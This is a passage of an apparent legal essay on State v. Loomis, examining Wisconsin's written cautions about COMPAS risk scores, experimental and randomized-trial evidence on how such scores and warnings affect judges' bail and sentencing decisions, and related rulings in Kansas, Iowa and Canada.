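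The result was probably right. Borowski had plenty of other reasons for prison, including recorded phone calls in which Jones encouraged his sister to talk the girl into an abortion and asked whether she could get the girl not to come to court. But the case is a weak test of the standard, because nobody argued that the scores had made the sentence harsher. The judges did not say what "determinative" means or ask whether Borowski would have chosen probation without the COMPAS report.

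Courts have also cited *Loomis* for general points about sentencing. In *State v. LeBlanc* (2025), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals cited it for the rule that the defendant must prove that the judge relied on an improper factor. LeBlanc argued that the judge had punished him for his views on extramarital sex. He lost because the judge had explicitly said those views played no part in the sentence, so a judge's own account can still carry great weight despite *Groth*.

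No Wisconsin decision overturning a sentence under the *Loomis* limits is widely known, although one could have gone unnoticed among the appeals courts' unpublished orders. The reasoning in *Jones* suggests why such a decision would be unusual. The length of a judge's comments is a poor measure of a score's influence, since a judge can give a score great weight in one sentence or spend ten minutes explaining why it deserves none. Treating brief comments as a good sign also gives judges a reason to say as little as possible about COMPAS, although Abrahamson wanted them to say more.

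## The written warnings and whether they work

Appeals courts rarely catch a judge who gives a COMPAS score too much weight, so a defendant's main protection is a judge who reads the score sensibly. The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to get judges to do so by requiring a written advisement in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment. In the main experiment on such warnings, the warnings changed people's estimates of a defendant's risk but not their bail decisions.

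### The five cautions

Part of the advisement repeats the limits on using a score, such as the rule that it may not determine whether someone goes to prison. The rest consists of five cautions about the tool:

- COMPAS is proprietary, and this has kept courts and defendants from learning how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
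- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as more likely to reoffend.
- COMPAS compares defendants to a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Risk tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

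The cautions about group data and the tool's purpose would apply even if COMPAS were very accurate. The other three give a judge reasons to doubt the risk score itself.

Bradley wrote that the advisement "must" list the limits and "should" inform judges of the cautions, which makes the cautions sound optional. But a footnote requires both, "consistent with due process".

Horne never saw this advisement, because he sentenced Loomis almost three years before the court wrote it. The court did not send the case back for him to reconsider the sentence with the warnings. But he had already seen something like two of the five cautions. Loomis's presentence report explained what the scores were for and that they rely on group data, as the opinion's text on FindLaw shows. That notice did not keep him from citing the score.

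### How much weight is the proper weight

The court expected judges who knew the tool's limits to be better able to assess its accuracy and "the appropriate weight to be given to the risk score". Bradley took the idea from Klingele's warning that officials who do not know a tool's limits will probably misuse it. The idea is reasonable, but a judge who knows that a score is imperfect still has to decide how much to discount it.

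In the Broward County test set of 1,440 people, 46 percent of those who reoffended had scored 7 or higher, compared with 26 percent of those who did not. A high score was therefore about 1.8 times as common among reoffenders. Suppose a judge thinks, before seeing the score, that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of reoffending within two years, or odds of 40 to 60. A high score multiplies those odds by 1.8, giving 72 to 60, or a chance of about 55 percent.

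Low scores were more informative. Only 14 percent of the reoffenders had scored 3 or lower, compared with 38 percent of those who did not reoffend. The same judge should lower the estimate from 40 percent to about 20 percent after seeing such a score.

Both adjustments are probably too large for a real sentencing, because much of the score repeats information from the defendant's criminal record, which the judge has already used. The Broward figures also may not hold in Wisconsin.

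None of the five cautions gives a judge even a rough figure of this kind. They also apply equally to high and low scores. A judge who becomes generally suspicious of COMPAS may ignore low scores, which the court hoped judges would use to keep people out of prison.

The caution about race is particularly hard to act on because it makes judges aware of a possible injustice without showing them how to correct it in the case before them. Judges may not sentence people by race, so they cannot take two points off every Black defendant's score, and discounting everyone's score would not remove the disparity.

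### The Harvard Law Review's objections

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* predicted in 2017 that the advisement would not make judges meaningfully sceptical. One of its complaints is that the cautions do not convey how strong the criticisms are. The advisement refers to "questions" that "some studies" have raised about race, but names no study and gives no figures. The comment points out that judges might discount the scores too much or too little.

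Bradley's own opinion supports this complaint. It reports ProPublica's findings on race plainly and cites studies in which COMPAS predicted reoffending better for white offenders than for Black ones. A judge who reads only the presentence report gets a much milder account.

The comment also argues that most judges could not evaluate COMPAS even if the warnings made them want to. Its method is secret, and there were few studies of such tools, partly because secrecy made them hard to study. The comment cites Abrahamson's admission that even the justices did not understand COMPAS.

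Judges can rely on a tool without knowing how it works if they know how reliable it is. They can rely on a breath test for alcohol without understanding the chemistry, for example, because other people have measured how often the test is wrong. A good track record in Wisconsin could likewise justify relying on COMPAS, even if Northpointe never published its weights. But according to the advisement itself, nobody has completed a Wisconsin validation study, so the judge has neither the tool's method nor a local record of its errors.

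The comment's remaining objection is that judges are under pressure to use the number. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposed criminal laws, endorses evidence-based sentencing, and some states already required judges to use risk tools. Such endorsements suggest to judges that the tools are reliable. People also tend to give more weight to evidence that looks expert and empirical, so a COMPAS chart could count for more than a defendant's own account of his life. Anchoring on a high score adds to the pressure.

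Some of this pressure comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Bradley described the state as "at the forefront" of evidence-based practice, so a trial judge who reads the whole opinion finds encouragement to use the scores as well as reasons to doubt them.

*Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, quotes law professor Danielle Citron as saying that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction." If that is true of judges, making them suspicious of a risk tool is not enough to stop them from relying on it. But field studies have so far found that judges often override risk tools, so this kind of deference seems less common than Citron feared.

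According to the comment, most defendants plead guilty, so most of what the judge knows comes from the presentence report. The report's wording therefore matters, but this does not show that a warning in it will work.

### An experiment with the court's warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 lay people in the United States who had jury experience. Participants were given a machine prediction for each of fifty past cases. They estimated the risk of reoffending, reported how confident they were and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years, and they varied the warnings and the task.

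| What the participants received | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Risk estimates and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the machine's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| The machine's prediction from the start, with no unaided decision first | Bail decisions did not change |
| More cases involving violent crime | Essentially the same, with predictions of either general or violent crime |
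| Feedback and an incentive to be right | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, an incentive and strong graphic warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The participants read and understood the warnings well enough to change their estimates. The most likely reason their bail decisions stayed the same is that bail is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose someone refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50 percent. If a warning lowers that person's estimate from 70 percent to 62, the defendant still stays in jail. A modest drop in the estimate would change the decision for only a few defendants, those already close to the cut-off.

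A warning about accuracy also does not settle what a judge should do at a given level of risk. Albright, an economist whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes, distinguishes an algorithm's prediction from a recommendation about how to act on it. Albright found that adding recommendations changed Kentucky judges' bail decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. The five cautions concern only the prediction, and the advisement's limits on the decision depend on the word "determine", which the court did not define.

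The results suggest that the cautions' vagueness, though critics complain of it, is not the main problem. Neither plain language nor a statement of the machine's accuracy made a noticeable difference. The *Harvard Law Review* comment was probably right that the court's warnings would do little, but stronger wording alone does not look like the remedy. More specific information might still help, since a general accuracy rate does not tell a judge how many people with this defendant's score went on to reoffend.

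The condition without a first unaided decision is the closest to a Wisconsin courtroom. People who have already committed to an answer tend to keep it, so neither the advice nor the warning has much chance to change their minds. A judge who receives a presentence report with the COMPAS chart attached has usually made no such commitment, so it matters that the warnings failed in this condition too. This result is not evidence against having judges write down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, because both versions tested what the warnings added, not whether deciding first reduces the score's influence.

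The result with graphic warnings is the most troubling for the court's theory. These participants had a reason to be accurate, learned whether they had been right, and saw a much stronger warning than Wisconsin requires. They finally became more sceptical, but about the wrong predictions. A useful warning would make people reject bad advice and keep good advice, but a warning that applies to every score gives them no way to tell the two apart.

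A warning that made people ignore predictions at random would still make them ignore good advice. If 65 of 100 predictions are right and people ignore 20 at random, they will on average ignore 13 right ones and 7 wrong ones. The participants did worse than that, because they were less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth. Perhaps they rejected predictions that clashed with their own impressions, which are also the ones they could learn the most from. Whatever the reason, making Wisconsin's warnings bigger and more alarming could lead judges to make worse use of the scores.

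### From lay people to judges

The warnings could work better on judges than on the participants, because judges have legal training, must give reasons and know that an appeals court may read them. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) acknowledges that the participants in such studies are lay people who do not make real decisions, but argues that the studies can still reveal general patterns in how people work with algorithms.

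Training does not protect judges from anchoring, the main problem that the *Harvard Law Review* comment describes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which professional judges or jurors showed anchoring, and they report evidence consistent with it in records of real cases. Judges also seem to simplify. In a bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule using only two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Judges who decide mainly on two or three facts are unlikely to take account of five cautions about a risk tool, although they may also pay little attention to the score.

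Judges also see the warnings far more often than participants in experiments do, because the same cautions must appear in every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment. A busy judge may therefore stop reading them.

The difference between bail and sentencing is harder to assess. Risk is only one consideration at sentencing, so a score, and any warning about it, should matter less there than in a bail decision. But judges also decide how long a sentence is, so a warning that slightly lowers a judge's estimate of risk could take some months off a prison term even if the defendant still goes to prison. An experiment on bail would miss that effect. It would also be an odd way for the warning to work, because the court had said that scores should not determine the length of a sentence at all.

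The study may also have found no effect from warnings because the algorithm's advice had little influence to begin with. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. If the advice had about as little influence in the later study, even a perfect warning could have changed only a few decisions, and researchers might not detect so small a difference. The result is therefore weaker evidence against warnings than it first appears. Warnings are also less necessary if judges respond to scores as weakly as these lay people did.

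The experiment also didn't include lawyers. In a Wisconsin courtroom, the defense attorney has the same presentence report as the judge and can point to the warnings, ask why a national sample should matter, or explain why this defendant is an exception. The warnings might help more when a lawyer argues from them than when a judge reads them alone. Nobody seems to have tested this. Defense lawyers would need to know enough about COMPAS to use the warnings well, and Loomis had needed an expert witness to make similar points.

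A different kind of notice also failed to change people's behavior in a more recent experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023). Participants received advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Advice promoting dishonesty made them more dishonest, but advice promoting honesty did not make them more honest. Participants behaved the same way when they were told whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. This is only indirect evidence about Wisconsin, because the researchers disclosed the source of the advice rather than its flaws, and the task did not involve predicting crime.

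### Alternatives to a warning

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* argues that the court gave judges more information when they needed better information. It notes that judges have to correct the biases of a tool that courts adopted partly to correct judges' own biases. It suggests stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods or restricting their use until more studies are available.

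Excluding secret tools would make the first caution unnecessary. But a public tool still relies on group data and can produce unequal error rates, so most of the other cautions would remain. Waiting for more studies would answer the caution about validation if someone did a study in Wisconsin. A court could encourage such a study by allowing the scores only after it was complete, instead of allowing them now with a note that no local study exists.

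Both measures have a drawback if the tool is useful. A judge without a score will still predict whether the defendant is dangerous, and unaided people often predict worse than statistical tools. Restricting COMPAS would also take away low scores that might have kept some defendants out of prison. The case for restricting it is strongest when judges use high scores to decide on prison, because the possible harm to the defendant is greatest then and the warnings are the main safeguard.

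A less drastic change would be to replace the cautions with figures. Next to a bar showing 8, the report could state how many Wisconsin offenders with that score were convicted of a new crime within three years and how many were not. This would at least give judges something to weigh, although the experiment gives little reason to expect it to change many decisions. The corrections department would first have to complete the validation study.

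### Keeping the cautions up to date

Bradley recognized that the cautions were based on what was known in 2016. If a Wisconsin validation study was completed, the advisement should drop the caution about validation or explain the results. She also wanted the other cautions updated regularly as new data arrived.

The caution about a national sample needed changing immediately, because the corrections department had already switched to Wisconsin norms. A judge who read that caution in a new assessment from that summer would have distrusted the score for a reason that no longer applied.

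The court set no schedule for updating the warnings and did not name anyone to do it. Corrections staff prepare the presentence reports, so the job presumably falls to their department, which chose COMPAS, pays for it and relies on it every day. The department therefore has the best access to new data, but also an interest in describing the tool favorably. The court did not ask anyone independent to check the wording.

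The department does not seem to have published the advisement it uses today. Wisconsin also keeps presentence reports confidential after sentencing, so researchers cannot easily find out whether judges still read the 2016 cautions or newer ones.

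## The effect of risk scores on judges' actual decisions

Bradley wrote the limits and warnings in *Loomis* to keep judges from giving a risk score too much weight, which assumes they would otherwise tend to. Experiments with lay people and two randomized trials in real courts suggest that scores change some decisions, but judges reject many of the tools' recommendations. The trials tested a tool other than COMPAS in bail decisions, and no randomized trial of COMPAS at sentencing appears to exist.

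### What lay people do with a score

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked 103 people in the United States to predict whether 50 Broward County defendants would reoffend within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction and a note that the program was right for 68 percent of defendants. They could then change their answer, and did so in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6 percent. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 percent.

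The 7.6 percent figure understates the advice's influence. Participants had already agreed with the program 71.7 percent of the time before they saw its prediction, so in most cases they had no reason to change. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23 percent of the time.

The researchers concluded that people follow favorable predictions more readily, because 260 of the changes were toward predicting no new crime and only 130 were toward predicting one. But the participants started out more pessimistic than the program, so they initially disagreed with many more of its favorable predictions than its unfavorable ones. After they saw the advice, disagreements fell by 18 percent where the program predicted no new crime and by 26 percent where it predicted one, so by that measure the unfavorable advice was more persuasive.

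In follow-up experiments with 20 people in each condition, participants did not rely on the program more when they learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended, or when they earned money for correct answers. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled how often they changed their answers. Judges are not paid to agree with COMPAS, but many care about reelection and promotion. If a court system criticized them for departing from the scores, they might follow the scores more closely even if the tool was no more accurate.

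Participants who already agreed with the advice were also more confident afterward than those who had disagreed, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Part of that gap may exist because the cases on which they agreed were easier, but it is consistent with Horne's remark that the COMPAS scores "reinforced" his view. A score may make a judge more confident in a prediction without changing it, and that confidence could affect the length of the sentence.

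Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a much larger influence. They randomly divided 554 people into a group that saw a risk score and a group that did not. Each person estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each of 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Both groups rated people from the same set of 500 defendants, so the researchers could calculate how far the score moved the estimates for each defendant:

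Influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score. If people estimate 40 percent without the score and 52 percent with it, and the score is 60 percent, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Someone who raises their estimate of a defendant's risk from 20 percent to 32 percent after seeing a score of 40 percent has responded strongly, but would still predict that the defendant will stay out of trouble. Grgić-Hlača and her coauthors also had participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while Green and Chen showed the score from the start, as a presentence report does. Of the 156 participants who explained how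 they used the score, 79 said they started from it. A score may therefore affect a judge's choice of the number of years more than the choice between prison and probation.

Participants in Green and Chen's experiment predicted better with the score. Their false positive rate fell from 17.7 to 14.8 percent, but the tool's rate was 10.1 percent, so they would have done even better by following it. They could not tell how accurate the tool was, and the more confident they felt, the worse they did. But they knew roughly how much the score had influenced them, which gives some support to asking a judge whether a score made a difference, as happened with Horne.

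The score's influence also varied with race. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the score was lower, race made almost no difference. But the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a small difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants, in 30 percent of predictions compared with 22 percent for white defendants. Race itself had no clear effect on these departures once the researchers controlled for age, charge and criminal record. Participants seem to have double-counted earlier arrests and convictions, which the score already included, and the Black defendants had more of both. Horne may also have counted Loomis's record twice.

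### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The first randomized trial of a modern risk tool in real court cases took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime. Unlike COMPAS, the PSA comes with a recommendation about bail. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners do not have to follow the PSA.

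In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the commissioner the PSA only for even-numbered cases. This worked much like a coin toss, so the two groups of cases should have differed only by chance and by the effect of the PSA. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job, family or record.

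Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They counted a false positive when the commissioner required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a false negative when the commissioner gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. The PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error.

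False positives are hard to count because nobody can see how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment let the researchers measure the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. If commissioners give signature bonds to 570 of these well-behaved people in one group and 550 in the other, they have wrongly required bail from 20 fewer people in the first group, whatever the unknown number is.

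They also estimated that if commissioners had followed the PSA every time, more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. So at least some of the commissioners' departures from the tool were improvements.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results. The PSA moved decisions toward its recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 58 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner did not have the PSA, compared with 45 percent when the commissioner did. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

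The researchers' best guess is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and that bail had little effect on behavior. They estimate that requiring bail would have prevented misconduct by only about 5 percent of the people arrested. Outcomes could therefore have failed to improve even if commissioners used the scores.

The 13-point difference among people who scored 5 is effectively a but-for test applied to a group. By this estimate, at least 13 in every 100 of them got cash bail instead of a signature bond because of the PSA. Nobody can identify them, because the commissioner could probably have given other reasons for bail in each case. They are in the same position as Brooks, the imaginary defendant who went to prison only because of his score.

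### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures from the trial, decisions agreed with the PSA 76 percent of the time when commissioners received it and 70 percent when they did not. Only the six-point difference measures the tool's influence, because commissioners and the tool both took account of the person's record and so often agreed anyway. Even a commissioner who required bail from a random quarter of the people arrested would have agreed with the PSA about 57 percent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures that is the rate of agreement for decisions made without it.

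*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which shows how misleading agreement can be. It covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The percentages in the table are calculated from the two trials' figures.

| | Wisconsin, no PSA | Wisconsin, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the PSA | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
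| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail when the PSA did not recommend release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

Utah judges agreed with the PSA much less often than Wisconsin commissioners did, but seeing it raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. Comparing only the overall agreement rates would therefore wrongly suggest that the tool had much more influence in Wisconsin.

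The overall bail rate can also hide the PSA's effect. In Wisconsin, about a quarter of people had to post cash bail whether or not the commissioner saw the PSA. Commissioners who saw it required bail more often from people it rated as risky and less often from everyone else, and the two changes canceled out. In Utah, judges were already much harsher than the tool, and the PSA mainly led them to release more people.

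Wisconsin commissioners and Utah judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. When they had the PSA, the Wisconsin commissioners gave signature bonds to 48 percent of the people for whom it recommended cash bail. The Utah judges required cash bail from 72 percent of the people it recommended releasing.

### Which advice judges reject

Judges elsewhere have also resisted advice to be lenient. Green and Chen describe a study of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk tool in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 percent of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, then fell back toward its old level.

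The research closest to *Loomis* concerns sentencing in Virginia, where a tool recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over time. Departures linked to an offender's age, marital status or employment tended to be lenient, while those linked to race meant longer sentences for Black offenders.

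Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that racial bias may explain this pattern. The data can't prove this, because judges may have seen relevant facts that the researchers could not. But the pattern does show that a tool's errors are only one possible source of racial disparity, since judges could set aside even perfectly fair recommendations more readily for one group. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated, using a simulation, that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending would have been slightly higher.

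Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who received randomly assigned cases, and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they departed from its recommendations. These judges were less likely than others to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

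The better judges apparently used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others reacted to facts that only seemed important. The sample is small, but the result supports Bradley's view that judges should be free to disagree with a score. It also suggests that some judges know better than others when to disagree.

### Modest effects and anchoring

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on decisions and that existing studies do not show that judges rely on them too much. One review they cite combined 22 studies and found that the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. That effect is more than modest, since it would lower a 50 percent incarceration rate to about 39 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the two randomized trials are better evidence.

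Modest effects seem to conflict with the concern in the *Harvard Law Review* that a high score will anchor judges and pull sentences upward. There is evidence that judges are prone to anchoring, but some of it concerns numbers that are easier to turn into a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, who used calculation errors in sentencing guidelines to test how much a recommended sentence influences the actual one. A COMPAS score of 8 is probably a weaker anchor than a recommended number of months, because it does not correspond to any particular sentence that a judge could adopt.

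The trials do not rule out anchoring at sentencing, because they tested choices among a few bail options rather than the length of a prison term. Green and Chen's participants, who gave a number instead of a yes or no, moved their answers more than halfway toward the score.

A score can also influence the judge through the lawyers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. At Loomis's sentencing, the prosecutor cited all three COMPAS bars. If a high score leads a prosecutor to ask for a longer sentence, it may affect the outcome even if the judge barely looks at the chart. The Dane County trial would have captured some of this effect, because the lawyers received the PSA whenever the commissioner did.

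### What the *Loomis* limits leave out

How often judges break the *Loomis* rule depends on what "determinative" means. If a score is determinative only when it decides the case alone, violations are probably rare, since judges in both trials rejected many recommendations. Under the but-for test, violations may be fairly common among defendants with high scores. If COMPAS affects prison decisions about as much as the PSA affected bail, a noticeable minority of these defendants would have received probation if the judge had not seen the score.

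The rule also does not prevent judges from following scores selectively. Suppose a judge cites high scores when sentencing Black defendants but finds reasons to disregard equally high scores for white defendants. Each sentence might rest on a serious crime and a long record, so the judge would have given independent reasons for it and the score would not be determinative. The unfairness would appear only in a comparison of many cases, but appeals courts review sentences one at a time.

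Judges can also ignore low scores, since Bradley's opinion permits them to use COMPAS to keep people out of prison but does not require it. The results from Utah and Kentucky suggest that permitting this use may have little effect where judges are used to being strict. A Wisconsin judge who sends a man with three low scores to prison does not have to mention the scores.

Wisconsin could require judges who imprison a low-scoring defendant to briefly explain why they departed from the score. Requiring judges to follow low scores would be a poor solution, because judges are sometimes right that a defendant is riskier than the score indicates. The corrections department already holds the scores, so researchers could match them with sentences and check whether judges depart from the scores more often for some groups than for others, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia.

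## Limits on algorithmic influence in other courts and statutes

Wisconsin tries to limit how much a risk score influences the judge, but that influence is hard to observe in any one sentencing. Other courts and legislatures have mostly regulated what is easier to check, such as whether the defendant saw the whole assessment or whether anyone had tested the tool on people like him. Some of these rules would have given Loomis rights he did not have in Wisconsin, though probably none would have shortened his sentence.

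### Access to the whole assessment

John Walls pleaded no contest in Kansas to making a criminal threat. The state's sentencing guidelines called for probation, so the main question was who would supervise him. Kansas law allowed the judge to choose community corrections, rather than the court's own officers, only if the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) rated Walls at moderate risk or above. It rated him high-risk, and the judge chose community corrections.

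Walls thought the rating was wrong because he had no record of violence and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the complete assessment but got only the cover page, which listed scores under general headings. The judge refused to hand over the rest because he read the relevant statute as covering only medical reports, and a court services officer had prepared the assessment.

In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence because his assessment had been withheld from the defense. The court held that the assessment was part of the presentence report, which the defense has a right to see. Withholding it also violated due process, because Walls could not challenge information the judge was required to rely on. Before the new sentencing, his lawyer was to receive the questions, the answers and the score for each item.

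Loomis saw the questions and answers but not the score for each item. A defendant who has the item scores and finds a wrong answer can work out how much the total should change. Item scores also show how much of a high rating comes from arrests already in the file, which would help a judge avoid counting the same record twice. They do not show whether the designer had good reasons for assigning those points.

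A Wisconsin court could follow *Walls* and still leave most of COMPAS secret. The Kansas judges excluded proprietary material from their order, noting that Walls had not asked for any. A defendant who made the same request about COMPAS would still not get the weights, which Northpointe keeps secret. The Kansas opinion is also unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

Walls got a new sentencing without proving that his score was wrong or that it had changed the result. The statute helped him because it barred the judge from choosing community corrections without a qualifying score. Judge Horne, by contrast, could have sent Loomis to prison whatever the COMPAS chart showed.

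### Legislative authority and timely objections

Iowa's Court of Appeals set a different limit in 2018. It reversed two prison sentences because it found no law that authorized judges to use risk tools at sentencing.

One of the defendants, Montez Guise, had kicked down an ex-girlfriend's door despite a no-contact order and pleaded guilty to burglary. The prosecution recommended probation. The presentence report reduced the result of a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised to one sentence stating that Guise should be under intensive supervision. According to the Court of Appeals opinion in the Caselaw Access Project, the trial judge repeated this and told him, "So for that reason, I'm not accepting the plea agreement." The judge sentenced Guise to up to ten years in prison.

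The judge tied the score to prison much more directly than Horne did in anything he said to Loomis. He treated a recommendation about how closely to supervise Guise as a reason not to leave him in the community. The judge also had other grounds for concern, since Guise had violated the no-contact order again and resisted arrest while awaiting sentence.

The other defendant, Sean Gordon, had scored as high-risk on a scale for sex offenders. In an excerpt in the Caselaw Access Project, the trial judge describes that score and then says that "all of these things" pointed to a sentence of up to ten years. The Court of Appeals ruled that the judge had abused his discretion because, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018), no statute or administrative rule specifically authorized the tools.

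The Iowa Supreme Court decided both cases and a third, *Buesing*, on the same day in December 2018. It held that none of the defendants had properly raised a constitutional objection at sentencing. Law professor Doug Berman, quoted in the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018), wrote that the court "dodges" the due process challenges. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), the court also threw out the lower court's ruling on legislative authority because Guise had not made that argument. He could still bring a separate case claiming that his lawyer had been ineffective.

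Four months later, in *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court held that judges have authority to consider risk tools at sentencing. Evan Headley's presentence report rated him high-risk for future violence and recommended prison, and his lawyer had no corrections to make. Iowa law tells judges to examine "all pertinent information" before sentencing. The court relied on dictionary definitions of "pertinent" and "information" and concluded that risk tools qualify "on their face" because they appear to predict future conduct. It did not examine how well they predict it, so its reasoning would also allow an untested questionnaire that appeared to predict crime.

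Iowa requires no warnings about a score and doesn't limit what it may determine, so a defendant there has less protection than Loomis had. But the constitutional question is still open in Iowa, and a lawyer could get a ruling on it by objecting at sentencing and presenting evidence about the tool.

The majority opinions in *Guise* and *Headley* do not cite *Loomis*, but Justice Appel cited it in a separate opinion in *Guise* that no other justice joined. Guise argued that due process requires a court to have information about a tool's limits, and Appel called the argument "certainly not frivolous". Iowa courts do not admit a DNA match without the probability of a random match, and Appel thought risk scores needed similar "statistical context". Appel also recalled that for more than a decade experts had testified that bullets matched, without making clear how little a match meant statistically.

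The *Loomis* warnings fall short of Appel's standard because they do not give a rate of reoffending for the defendant's score. Iowa judges may not hold dismissed charges or arrests without conviction against a defendant, but Appel objected that a tool that counts them brings them in "the back door". That objection would also apply to COMPAS, where Loomis's answers included twelve earlier arrests.

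Appel also explained why a right to challenge a score may be hard to use. Defendants usually receive the presentence report only a few days before sentencing, and a serious challenge requires an expert and several weeks. Someone in jail who hopes for probation would have to stay there longer to contest the score. Appel concluded that a court should not use the statistics if the defendant has had no adequate opportunity to attack them. But many defendants will reasonably decline that opportunity if taking it means spending more weeks in jail, and some lawyers may also prefer not to draw attention to a bad score.

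Later challenges by Iowa defendants have also failed. In 2021, Eric Campbell lost his due process claim because nobody had objected in the trial court (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2021). Ryan Allen did preserve an argument, that the tool had counted his unemployment before prison although he now had a prison job, but the Court of Appeals rejected it in March 2025 (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2025).

A month earlier, the same court had vacated the sentences in *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (Iowa Judicial Branch, 2025). Sheets complained that the trial judge had not realized he could consider the risk information, which Sheets presumably thought would help his case. At resentencing, the judge does not have to give a favorable score any weight, but he cannot refuse to consider it because he thinks the law forbids it.

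### Proof that a tool works for the people it scores

Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a gap in the evidence much like the one in Wisconsin, where nobody had completed a validation study. Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service had considered his results on tests of psychopathy and risk when it set his security level, denied him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole. He challenged five such tools, which had been developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people.

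Ewert could not prove that his scores were wrong. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the difference was tolerable. The government's expert considered the tools valid, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight. One study had found that the psychopathy test predicted reoffending by Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because of its small sample. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to produce false results.

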